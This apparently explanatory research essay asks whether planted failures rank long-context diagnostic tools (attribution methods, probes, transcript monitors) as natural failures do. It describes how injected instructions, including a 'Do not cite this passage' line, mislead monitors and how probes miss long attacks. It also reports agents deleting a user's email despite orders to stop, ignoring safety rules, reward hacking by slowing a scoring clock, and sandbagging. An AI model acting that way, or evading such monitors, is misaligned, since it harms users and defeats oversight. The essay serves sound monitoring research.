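# Do Planted Needles Rank Long-Context Diagnostic Tools as Natural Failures Do?

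## The question, the tools and the two kinds of test

A large language model reads its input, called its context, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long context contains thousands to millions of tokens. It might be a set of contracts or the running record of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a mail client or a database. Agents accumulate text quickly. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of software tasks that take agents hours, the median attempt used 7.6 million tokens across all its calls to the model, although most of that was the same text resent with each call.

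When a model fails on an input of that size, the cause is hard to find because it may be one sentence among thousands. Researchers have built several kinds of diagnostic tool to help. Attribution methods trace an output back to parts of the input, probes read the model's internal state, and monitors read the transcript. Developers mostly test these tools on failures they planted themselves, because they then know the cause. But users care about natural failures, which nobody planted, so it matters whether the tool that does best on planted failures also does best on natural ones.

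### A constraint 60,000 tokens back

Suppose a user's first message asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to ask before deleting anything. The agent lists folders, opens messages, proposes labels, and asks before deleting. After about a hundred steps, the transcript is 60,000 tokens long. The user then writes "carry on with the inbox", and at step 112 the agent deletes 200 messages without asking. The rule is still at the top of the context, nobody has withdrawn it, and there is no attacker.

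Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built almost this case, with shorter histories of about 6,000 tokens. They wrote 103 scenarios and ran each one with the safety rule restated when the task resumed, and again with the rule only in the earlier history. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the job unsafely in 1.0% of the long runs with the reminder and in 12.4% without it. In 11.5% of matched pairs, the agent was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it, which is fairly direct evidence that the earlier rule no longer affected its behavior.

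Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found a similar decline in debugging sessions of up to about 35,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% of the time at turn 16, but it kept including a required incident number in every response. The ban is only a stand-in for real security rules, and one model, Gemma 4 31B, showed hardly any decline. Sixty thousand tokens is more than either study used, but it is not an unusual distance. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that nears an obstacle with tens of thousands of tokens in context and the constraint near the beginning.

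Several explanations for why the inbox agent deleted the messages fit the transcript about equally well. The rule may have had less influence on the model as it got further back in the context. One of the emails may have contained a line like "feel free to bin all of this", which the model took as permission. Or the model may have read "carry on" as the approval it was supposed to wait for. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and the diagnostic tools are meant to help identify which one is right.

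An attribution method would score every part of the input by how much it contributed to the delete command. It might give a high score to "carry on with the inbox", a middling one to the email about binning, and almost nothing to the rule. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed scores of this kind for each token, measuring how much it pushed a model towards a wrong word and away from a right one.

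A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect some property, here perhaps "this run has gone wrong". It would return a number at each step, which might stay near 0.1 for most of the record and jump to 0.9 at step 112. A monitor is a model that reads the transcript. It would return a verdict, often with the step where the problem occurred, such as "step 112 deletes mail without the approval that the first message required".

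These three outputs give different kinds of information. The monitor's verdict identifies the rule, while the probe's number shows only when things went wrong. The attribution scores are hard to interpret in a case like this one, because the most important text is a rule that contributed too little. Someone has to decide in advance whether a tool that points to the email about binning has found the cause.

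### The needle test, and what tool testers took from it

The practice of planting text in long inputs comes from the needle-in-a-haystack test for models. As Hong, Troynikov and Huber describe it in *Context Rot*, the tester places a known sentence (the needle) in a long document of unrelated text (the haystack) and prompts the model to retrieve it. Greg Kamradt put the code for the test online in November 2023 as *Needle In A Haystack*. His haystack was a series of essays by the investor Paul Graham. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reproduces his needle, a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model was asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

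The tester then varies the length of the haystack and the depth at which the needle lies. The original charts, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall began to fall in the longer documents when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Such simple questions have since become easy. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers them with high accuracy wherever the needle lies, even near its context limit. But when Hong and colleagues made the needle share less meaning with the question, or added sentences that nearly answered it, the 18 models they tested got worse faster as the input grew.

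The test became popular because it is easy to mark. The tester wrote the needle, so they know the right answer and exactly where it lies, and nobody has to read the haystack.

Tool testing uses the same method for a different purpose. Here the needle is something that makes the model fail. The tester inserts it, records what it is and where it went, lets the model fail, and then scores a diagnostic tool on whether it points to that position. The tester's record serves as the ground-truth label, or correct answer, for scoring the tool. Software engineers have long tested debugging tools in a similar way, by injecting faults into programs.

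Examples differ in what they insert. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, compares attribution methods by how many inserted attacks still succeed on long inputs. Who&When Pro, one of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao (2026) examine in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step so that the agent makes an error there, lets the run continue, and uses that step's number as the label. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) wanted faults "with a known source" in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, so their injector alters the input or output of one stage while the system runs.

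Researchers often have little alternative to making their own test cases. *CatchBench* (2026), which covers failures such as agents acting on out-of-date information, explains that it built its cases because labelled real ones "do not exist at scale".

A planted failure is one that a tester produces on purpose by inserting a known cause into a long input or transcript. The inbox scenarios of Shen and colleagues count as planted because the researchers wrote both the rule and the request that conflicts with it, even though most runs end safely. The label also involves some assumptions, because it records what the tester inserted, and an insertion may do no harm. Naveed and colleagues found that later stages absorbed many of the faults they injected. Inserting a cause can also leave traces in the text that are unrelated to the failure but that a tool can detect.

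### Failures nobody planted

A natural failure is one that nobody induced. It turns up in ordinary use or in ordinary test runs, and people label it afterwards.

The inbox story has a natural counterpart. In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest deletions but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway and continued despite several messages ordering it to stop. In an account reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older parts of an overlong record with a summary. The same instruction had worked on a small "toy inbox", but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process.

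That account is plausible, but the user inferred it after the event. Another user suggested that OpenClaw had other standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find and might have missed one, and wrote, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

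The correct diagnosis depends on which explanation is true. If compaction removed the rule, it was not in the model's input at the moment of deletion, so no attribution method could have scored it. If a leftover "be proactive" line caused the deletion, an attribution method might have found that line immediately.

*Governance Decay* (2026) plants much the same failure. Each of its scenarios opens with a policy, continues with harmless turns until the record is long enough for compaction, and ends with a request that breaks the policy if completed in the obvious way. Researchers can run the same session with and without compaction and see what changes, whereas Yue had only one inbox and one run.

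Even experts with time to study a natural failure disagree about its cause. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts labelled failures in systems of several cooperating agents. Their first independent judgements agreed at 0.72 on which component was responsible and at 0.64 on the step where the failure began, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

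Strict standards of proof also shrink the sample. Tan and colleagues kept a failure only if they could find the first wrong token and a replacement for it that brought the model back on course. Of 300 failures on a benchmark of long agent tasks, 17.0% met this standard. That leaves about 50 cases, which may not resemble the other 250.

Testers can plant as many failures as they want and label each one, but planted failures reflect the tester's idea of how models fail. Natural failures show how models actually fail, but there are few of them and their labels are partly a matter of opinion. Either kind can be used in a testbed, which is a set of failure cases with known or agreed causes plus a set of harmless cases. Without the harmless cases, a monitor that reported a failure in every transcript would look perfect.

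### Order and absolute score

Most people would expect tools to score lower on natural failures, if only because the labels are less reliable and the causes harder to separate. Whether they do is a separate question from which tool is best. A team choosing one tool needs to know which ranks first, and a planted testbed can rank the tools correctly even if all its scores differ from those on natural failures.

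The table scores three invented tools, A, B and C, by the share of cases in which each tool's first guess is the labelled cause. It gives one set of planted results and two possible sets of natural results.

| Tool | Planted failures | Natural failures, order kept | Natural failures, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 60% |

Every tool loses points in both natural columns, and the average drops from 80% to 50% in both. If the order holds, a team that picked A on the planted results overestimates A but has still picked the best tool. If the order reverses, the same team gets 40% when it could have had 60% with C. That 20-point difference is the team's regret, the natural-failure performance it gave up by choosing the planted winner. Rank agreement, which measures how closely one order matches another, is 1 in the first case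 and −1 in the second.

Knowing only that scores fall by an average of 30 points on natural failures therefore doesn't help a reader choose between tools. High rank agreement also wouldn't mean that a tool is good. A team deciding whether to rely on any of these tools to monitor its agents needs their absolute scores on natural failures, where even the best tool in the invented example misses the cause in two out of five cases.

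As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run attribution methods, probes and monitors together on both planted and natural long-context failures, so the evidence has to come from the closest paired comparisons, which do not all agree. Naveed and colleagues compared three fault-finding tools on injected and natural faults. All three scored lower on the natural faults, but the same tool ranked first on both.

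Xu and Gao come closer to the full comparison. They scored a probe, a simple word-based classifier and four monitors on 108 injected and 55 natural agent failures, but included no attribution method. The probe ranked first of the six on injected failures and fifth on natural ones. Subject matter may explain part of that drop, because every coding failure in their test set was injected.

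## How the tools work and what planting makes easier

Xu and Gao's probe may have ranked first on injected failures because of something in the injections that had little to do with failing. Whether that is plausible depends on what each tool computes. A planted failure usually has a single cause that someone wrote deliberately and put in one place. These features make diagnosis easier for some tools and, in a few cases, harder.

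### Attribution by leaving text out

The simplest way to check whether a text mattered is to run the model again without it. Methods based on this idea divide the input into texts $T_1$ to $T_n$, such as sentences or 100-word passages. They then measure $v(R)$, the probability that the model repeats its original output when its context holds only a subset $R$ of those texts.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compare several ways of turning these probabilities into scores. Single-text contribution gives the model one text at a time, so $T_i$ scores $v(\{T_i\})$. Leave-one-out starts from the full set of texts $\mathcal{T}$, removes one and records the drop, which is $v(\mathcal{T}) - v(\mathcal{T}\setminus\{T_i\})$. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members:

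$$\phi(T_i)=\sum_{R\subseteq \mathcal{T}\setminus\{T_i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R\cup\{T_i\})-v(R)\bigr]$$

Suppose the texts go into an empty context one at a time. The Shapley value of $T_i$ is the average rise in the probability when $T_i$ goes in, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in $R$ come before $T_i$.

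These scores can disagree completely. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob, another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model answers "Alice". Single-text contribution gives both texts a low score because neither supports the answer alone. Leave-one-out gives both a high score because removing either one leaves the answer unsupported. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the text added last gets the credit and each text is added last half the time.

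Suppose the question is when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text correctly gives the date as April 22, 2025, and another is an injected instruction to output that same date. Either text alone is enough to produce the answer, so removing one changes almost nothing. Leave-one-out therefore gives both texts a score near zero, although together they fully explain the answer.

The table gives the scores for idealized versions of these cases, in which the model produces the output with probability 1 if it has what it needs and 0 otherwise.

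| Cause of the output | Single-text contribution | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A is enough, and nothing else matters | A: 1 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| A and B are both needed | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 | A: ½, B: ½ |
| Either A or B is enough | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 0 | A: ½, B: ½ |

The top row describes a test with one sufficient needle. Such a test can't distinguish the three methods, so the one that uses the least compute looks as good as the most careful one.

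The main experiment on TracLLM favors single-text contribution even more. Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents that averaged between 10,000 and 18,000 words, and each copy could work by itself. Single-text contribution reached a precision of 0.94 to 0.98, so nearly all the passages it returned contained injected text. TracLLM tied with it but took roughly a hundred times as long. Leave-one-out scored only 0.17 to 0.21, because removing one copy left the other four in place.

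Then they split the cause between two inserted texts, one stating Bob's favorite phrase and the other telling the model to ignore the query and output that phrase. Single-text contribution found only 14% of the inserted texts, against 95% for TracLLM. When they planted false facts in the same two-part way, it found 36%, against 91% for TracLLM. They ran these cases on GPT-4o-mini and compared its outputs by similarity of wording, because they could not rely on access to its probabilities. The ranking of the simple methods therefore depends heavily on how the tester plants the needles. Leave-one-out and single-text contribution both score well with one sufficient needle, but repeating the needle hurts leave-one-out and splitting it in two hurts single-text contribution.

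Natural failures could resemble any of the three rows. The inbox agent might not have deleted anything unless it had read both "carry on with the inbox" and the email about binning. Long records also contain repeated information, so five retrieved documents might all contain the same outdated price. How these methods rank on natural failures would depend on how common each pattern is.

The table leaves out the pattern that matters most for the inbox case. If the agent ignored the rule about asking first, removing the rule should make deletion about as likely as before, or more likely. The rule's leave-one-out score would then be zero or negative, so a list of the highest-scoring texts wouldn't include it. Tests with injected instructions never expose this problem, because the inserted text always pushes the model towards the wrong output.

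### Making removal affordable

Exact Shapley values can't be computed for a long input, because 200 texts have more subsets than anyone could run. Testers sample random orders of the texts instead, but in the TracLLM tests even 20 orders took more than an hour per output on the longest documents.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) saves time by fitting a simple model to the behavior of the large one. It draws random subsets of the texts, including each text with probability one half, and measures the probability of the original output given each subset. It then converts these probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear formula whose weights, one per text, are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. One example needed only 32 subsets for a context of 98 sentences.

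The shortcut works because only a few sentences usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, in summaries and answers to questions, removing a single sentence from the context usually changed the probability of a given statement by less than a factor of two. A needle fits that assumption, but a method that pushes small weights to zero could entirely miss a failure that builds up from thirty small misunderstandings.

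Repetition also hurts ContextCite. If a context contains five copies of a needle and any one is enough to produce the response, a particular copy makes a difference in a random half of the context only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in sixteen. With idealized probabilities, its average effect is therefore 1/16, while its Shapley value is 1/5. This may partly explain why ContextCite's precision with five injected copies was 0.72 to 0.90, below TracLLM's, even with 500 subsets.

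Cohen-Wang and colleagues also test attribution without a needle. They remove the texts that a method scored highest and record how far the probability of the output falls. This works on any output, including natural failures. But it measures influence, which is different from fault, and it has its own bias. When testers remove only one text, leave-one-out wins by definition, because it calculates exactly that drop in probability.

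TracLLM narrows the search in stages. Given 200 texts and asked for the five most important, it would start with eight groups of 25 and score each group as a single text. It keeps the best five groups, splits each in half, scores the halves and again keeps five. After about six rounds, single texts are left. It scores at most ten groups per round, so the number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the length. For the Shapley scores, it averages only the largest 20% of the rises, because some orders are uninformative about a text, as half of them are for each text in the Alice example. A text's final score is the highest of its single-text contribution, leave-one-out and Shapley scores.

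Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds the responsible texts if the output appears only when all of them are present, or if it appears whenever at least one is. These conditions are the lower two rows of the table, and a single sufficient needle meets both. A natural failure may meet neither. If many texts each contribute a little, an early round could discard a group that contains several of them.

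### Attribution from inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes attention weights that set how much it draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Every run already produces these weights, which makes them convenient to use as attribution scores. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found that a plain average of the weights works only moderately well. Much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, and when several texts lead to the same output, the attention spreads out among them.

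AttnTrace deals with each problem separately. It averages attention over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing texts appear together less often. With five planted false documents among the 50 that the model retrieved, AttnTrace's precision on one set of questions was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. It took about 8 seconds, compared with 135 for TracLLM. When two texts were jointly needed, the two tools performed about equally well.

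AttnTrace needs the model's internal weights, so for outputs from closed models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues ran the traceback on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They still recovered 92% of the inserted instructions. This is useful for investigating attacks, but planting probably helped, because an instruction to output a particular answer affects most models in much the same way. A natural failure may be peculiar to the model that produced it, and a substitute model might then have no such failure to trace.

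Attention shows where the model drew its information from, without showing whether that information pushed it towards the right output or the wrong one. The contrastive method that Tan and colleagues used on benchmark failures does separate the two. It starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and takes the difference

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{wrong token})-\ell(\text{correct token})$$

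For the inbox agent, the wrong token might begin a delete command and the correct one a question to the user. Tan and colleagues required a difference of more than 1, which means the wrong token is at least 2.7 times as likely as the correct one.

The method then divides this difference among the input tokens by working backwards through the network. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, that technique has a rule for each type of layer, and each rule passes a unit's share of the result down to the units that fed it, so that the shares in every layer add up to the output score. AttnLRP, the version that Tan and colleagues chose, has rules for attention layers and relaxes the exact sum. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives the short form of the calculation:

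$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

Here $z$ is the score to explain, $x$ is the network's representation of the input, the tilde marks a gradient computed with the modified rules, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. One backward pass gives a score for every token, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each text.

A token's score is positive if it pushed the model towards the mistake and negative if it pushed the model away from it. This could help with the inbox by distinguishing a rule that pushed the model away from the mistake too weakly, which would have a small negative score, from a rule that had no effect, which would score zero. But a test that counts only the highest positive score would mark the method wrong in both cases.

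Contrastive attribution needs a wrong token and a right one, and planting supplies both without extra work. A tester who injects "output April 22" already knows the wrong answer and gets the right one from the run without the injection. For their natural failures, Tan and colleagues needed four language models to propose the first wrong token and people to check the proposals, and most of the agent failures still yielded no usable pair.

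### Probes

A probe works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The simplest kind is linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it as

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, taken from a layer in the middle of the model, and $w$ is a list of learned weights. The probe scores each token and averages the scores. In training, developers supply examples with labels of 1 (harmful, or failed) and 0 (harmless), and an optimizer adjusts $w$ and a constant $b$ until $f(S)+b$, converted to a probability, comes as close as possible to the labels. The probe then raises an alarm whenever its output passes a chosen threshold.

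Averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short signal in a long input. If 100 tokens score 5 and all the others score 0, the mean is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 in a prompt of a million. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in probes they had trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

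They largely solved the problem by using the probe's highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. The probe then missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, even though its training included no long examples. But those attacks were needles that the researchers had made by placing a short harmful request at the beginning or end of a huge body of code, or just before its last part. A ten-token window is very well suited to a cause that sits in one place.

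The same study includes attacks in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. The windowed probe missed 26.25% of these, although its training had included similar conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 13.51% of these gradual attacks and 6.06% of the long needles. The probe therefore missed fewer attacks than the monitor when the cause was compact, but more when it was spread out. Both sets of attacks are artificial, and part of the monitor's lead comes from raising more alarms, since it also flagged 19.67% of harmless conversations about security, against 11.48% for the probe. Even so, the two types of tool swapped ranks, and one likely reason is how spread out the cause was.

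A probe can exploit more than location. Training rewards any pattern in the activations that separates the labels, even one unrelated to the failure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations, and that with so many numbers per token, some of the correlations will be spurious. For example, a tester might make a hundred failures by having one language model add a misleading line to each transcript, and leave the harmless transcripts unchanged. A probe could then separate the two groups perfectly by detecting that model's prose style. It would score well on new failures planted the same way but might be useless on Summer Yue's inbox.

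There is some evidence that probes pick up style. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam, using one to ten real examples and more written by a language model. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing it to ten or twenty times the original number made the probes worse, which the researchers attributed to overfitting to the style of the generated text. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its early attempts relied too much on particular words to show that a conversation was high-stakes, so the researchers changed their prompts to get more variety.

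In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) measured the loss directly by comparing lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on instructed lies separated new instructed lies from honest answers perfectly. On spontaneous lies, their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer, was 0.918. Probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. The gap was much wider when the probe had to classify lies by type. After training on instructed lies, it identified every instructed fabrication but only 16.4% of spontaneous ones. It also labelled nearly all honest answers correctly, which suggests that it misclassified many spontaneous fabrications as honest answers or as another type of lie.

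A perfect score on the artificial test thus did not predict the trouble on the more natural one. The "spontaneous" lies were still answers to short scenarios that another model had written, so real failures over long inputs could differ even more from the artificial test. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, and that training on them makes a probe learn something more general. But a language model also labelled those lies, and noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setup.

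The best recent result for probes comes from a broad training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They balanced the set for length and number of messages. In the sources where the models wrote their own lies, they added text from elsewhere so that the probe could not identify lies by who wrote them. To check an agent, they add a question after each step, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for, and compare the probe's score when the reply is "Yes" with its score when the reply is "No". The probe is applied only to this last exchange, so its score is not averaged over the whole transcript.

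On long agent runs in the SHADE-Arena test, the best of these probes had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The probes also improved as the training set grew. These results show that probes trained on largely artificial data can work on very different transcripts. But the failures in SHADE-Arena are planted too, because the agent is instructed to pursue a hidden side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested transfer from one artificial setting to another, and did not test how the probes would do on an agent that simply lost track of a rule.

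A probe's performance depends so much on its training that probes are hardly a single tool. Across 2,000 probes for deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Ranking a single badly chosen probe on a testbed therefore gives little evidence about probes in general.

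### Monitors

A monitor can read a whole transcript at once and name the step that went wrong, or it can go through the transcript in order and judge each step in light of the earlier ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods, along with a two-stage version that picks the responsible agent first and then the step. None of the three was consistently best across the seven small open models tested.

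When a transcript is too long or too expensive to read whole, developers can split it into chunks, have the monitor read each one separately, and combine the verdicts. This works well for a needle, because the whole cause fits into one chunk that looks suspicious by itself. In the inbox failure, the rule would be in the first chunk and the deletion in the last, and each looks harmless without the other. The monitor could catch the failure only if something, such as a running summary, carried the rule forward, and a summary can lose the rule, as Yue believed her agent's did.

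Most needles are easier to detect than natural causes, even for a monitor that reads everything. A monitor can flag a sentence about ignoring previous instructions in a Wikipedia article because it doesn't belong there, without working out what it did to the model. A natural cause, such as a vague request or a correct document about last year's product, usually fits its context. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides evidence on this from reward hacks, in which a model gets credit for a coding task by exploiting how the task is graded. Language models were much worse at detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the surrounding work than hacks that show in the form of the code. The models did better when they could compare a suspicious run with harmless ones.

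Length seems to have little effect on strong monitors when the target is conspicuous. In the cyberattack tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% of the short attacks and 13.42% of the ones in very long prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite's miss rate rose from 11.37% to 55.41%. Finding the decisive mistake in an agent's run is harder. Zheng and colleagues tested five frontier models on this task with Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs labeled with the earliest decisive error. The models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of the longer ones (29 steps on average).

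Part of that drop is expected, since a random guess would be right about one time in nine on the short runs and one time in 29 on the long ones. The ranking of the monitors also changed, with GPT-5.6 Terra best on the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 best on the long ones. But the scores on the long runs differ by multiples of about 3.6 points, which suggests that there were only 28 long runs and that Opus 4.8 led by a single case.

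Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the same transcripts. Each probe scored the activation at the last token of every step and picked the highest-scoring step. The probes found the right step 37% to 48% of the time on the short runs and 18% to 29% on the long ones. They did much better than the same small models did as monitors, but worse than the best frontier monitors. Longer runs lowered the accuracy of both probes and monitors, so a planted testbed with short transcripts and a natural one with long transcripts could produce different scores even if planting had no effect.

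The effect of length on a monitor's performance also varies by model. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

Some detectors fail on long inputs by flagging everything. DataSentinel, a model trained to recognize injected instructions, marked every clean long document in the AttnTrace tests as malicious. When Wang and colleagues passed it only the three passages that AttnTrace had scored highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of the attacks. The combination works against needles because a sufficient needle nearly always ranks in the top three. Like attribution alone, it would miss a rule that the model ignored, because the detector would never receive that passage.

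Planting can also make a monitor's job harder, because some needles are instructions and the monitor reads them. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the passages behind an answer, it found 78% to 88% of the planted false facts. After they added "Do not cite this passage" to each one, it found 37% to 55%. Natural failures that involve no attacker rarely contain such a line, so a testbed full of hostile needles could rank monitors too low.

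### Predicted changes in rank

The last column of the table gives predictions about each tool's place relative to the others. They are based on how the tools work and assume that the natural and planted transcripts are about equally long. No study has yet tested them across all three families. Xu and Gao's result fits the row on narrowly trained probes, but it is weak support because the prediction was made after the result. The row on ignored rules is the easiest to refute. If a leave-one-out method regularly put such rules near the top of its list, that would show that the reasoning is wrong.

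| Family and tool | Advantage from planting | Expected movement in rank on natural failures (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: single-text contribution | Each needle is enough to cause the failure by itself | Falls, most of all where two or more texts are jointly needed |
| Attribution: leave-one-out | Large with a single needle; a handicap with repeated needles | Rises above single-text contribution on joint causes; stays low where the record repeats the cause |
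| Attribution: Shapley values, ContextCite, TracLLM | A few texts explain the whole output | Rises above single-text contribution; falls where many texts each contribute a little |
| Attribution: AttnTrace | The needle draws concentrated attention, and a substitute model reacts to it in the same way | Keeps its lead within the family when misleading text is the cause; falls when only a substitute model is available |
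| Any attribution method that lists the highest positive scores | The inserted text always pushes towards the failure | Falls below monitors when the cause is a rule that the model ignored |
| Attribution: contrastive, with AttnLRP | The tester already knows the wrong and the correct token | Rises within the family on ignored rules if negative scores count; gives no answer in many other cases |
| Probe trained on one planting recipe | Inserted text has a recognizable style and sits in one place | Falls furthest of all |
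| Probe trained on broad data with controls for style and length | Small | Roughly holds its place; falls behind strong monitors on failures that develop gradually |
| Monitor that reads the whole transcript | The needle looks out of place; hostile needles can mislead it | Rises above narrowly trained probes, even though its own score drops |
| Monitor that reads in chunks | The whole cause fits into one chunk | Falls below monitors that read the whole transcript |

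## Collecting and labelling natural failures

Testing these predictions requires natural failures. The collector chooses a source of transcripts, searches it for candidates, confirms that each is a real failure, locates the cause, adds comparable harmless cases and records what was dropped. Each step can favor one kind of tool, so a carelessly collected set of natural failures can produce as misleading a ranking as a planted set.

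### Choosing a source

Transcripts of ordinary use show what people ask for. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, gathered 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software projects. The developers had published these logs or agreed to share them, so the sample over-represents early adopters and under-represents private company projects. The logs record the conversation but not the state of the project, so a collector can't easily rerun a failure.

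Ordinary test runs are easier to work with because they come with a score, and the tester can usually start the same environment again.

The source of the failures also determines which tools a study can compare. Comparing all three families requires runs of a model with public weights, because probes and the faster attribution methods use the model's internals. Tan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to trace, for their agent failures. But small models may fail in ways that larger ones no longer do.

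The collector should also save the exact input to every model call. In Summer Yue's case, a log of the whole conversation would still contain her instruction to wait, even if compaction had removed it from what the model received.

### Searching for candidates

In October 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset from a well-documented search for behavior that makes test results untrustworthy. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR mainly looked for reward hacking and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. In one reward hack, an agent asked to speed up a program slowed the scoring script's clock by a factor of a thousand.

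To find examples in its existing runs, METR investigated suspiciously high or otherwise odd scores, searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and had models classify some of the transcripts. People reviewed every reward hack before it went into the dataset. This produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking, plus smaller groups of other behaviors, such as 32 runs in which the agent gave up with plenty of its budget left.

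The search for sandbagging found almost no examples, so METR produced some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and avoid getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. Nearly all of the sandbagging examples come from these 1,505 prompted runs.

METR then tested monitors on the transcripts that people had reviewed. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking, the natural failure, and 0.91 for sandbagging, the prompted one. The two sets differ in behavior as well as origin, so the gap doesn't show that natural failures are easier to detect. A reward hack usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while sandbagging may be visible only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors did about as well on reward hacking but noticeably worse on sandbagging. The prompted runs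 also come from a single model and the natural ones from many.

A fair comparison would need planted reward hacks, but METR reports that prompting models to reward hack "did not work very well". MALT therefore can't show whether planting changes the ranking of monitors. Its natural half has so few cases that it gives only a rough ranking. The AUROC of one monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, could lie between 0.79 and 0.89.

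### When the search favors a tool

Searching for failures with the tool being tested can inflate that tool's score. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark, reports that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had 18 reward hacks in 789 runs and that METR's monitor missed 16.7% of them, which would be three. If METR had searched only with that monitor, it would have collected the other 15 cases, and the monitor would have scored 100% on them.

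This is selection bias, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 failures. Monitor A catches 60 of them, and Monitor B, built on a similar model, also catches 60, including 52 that A catches. A probe catches 70, independently of which ones the monitors catch. Users complain about 50 of the failures, independently of which tools catch them. The table shows how each tool's score depends on how the collector finds the cases.

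| Tool | All 100 failures | 60 found by monitor A | 80 found by monitor A or complaints | 50 found by complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 60% | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Monitor B | 60% | 87% | 70% | 60% |
| Probe | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

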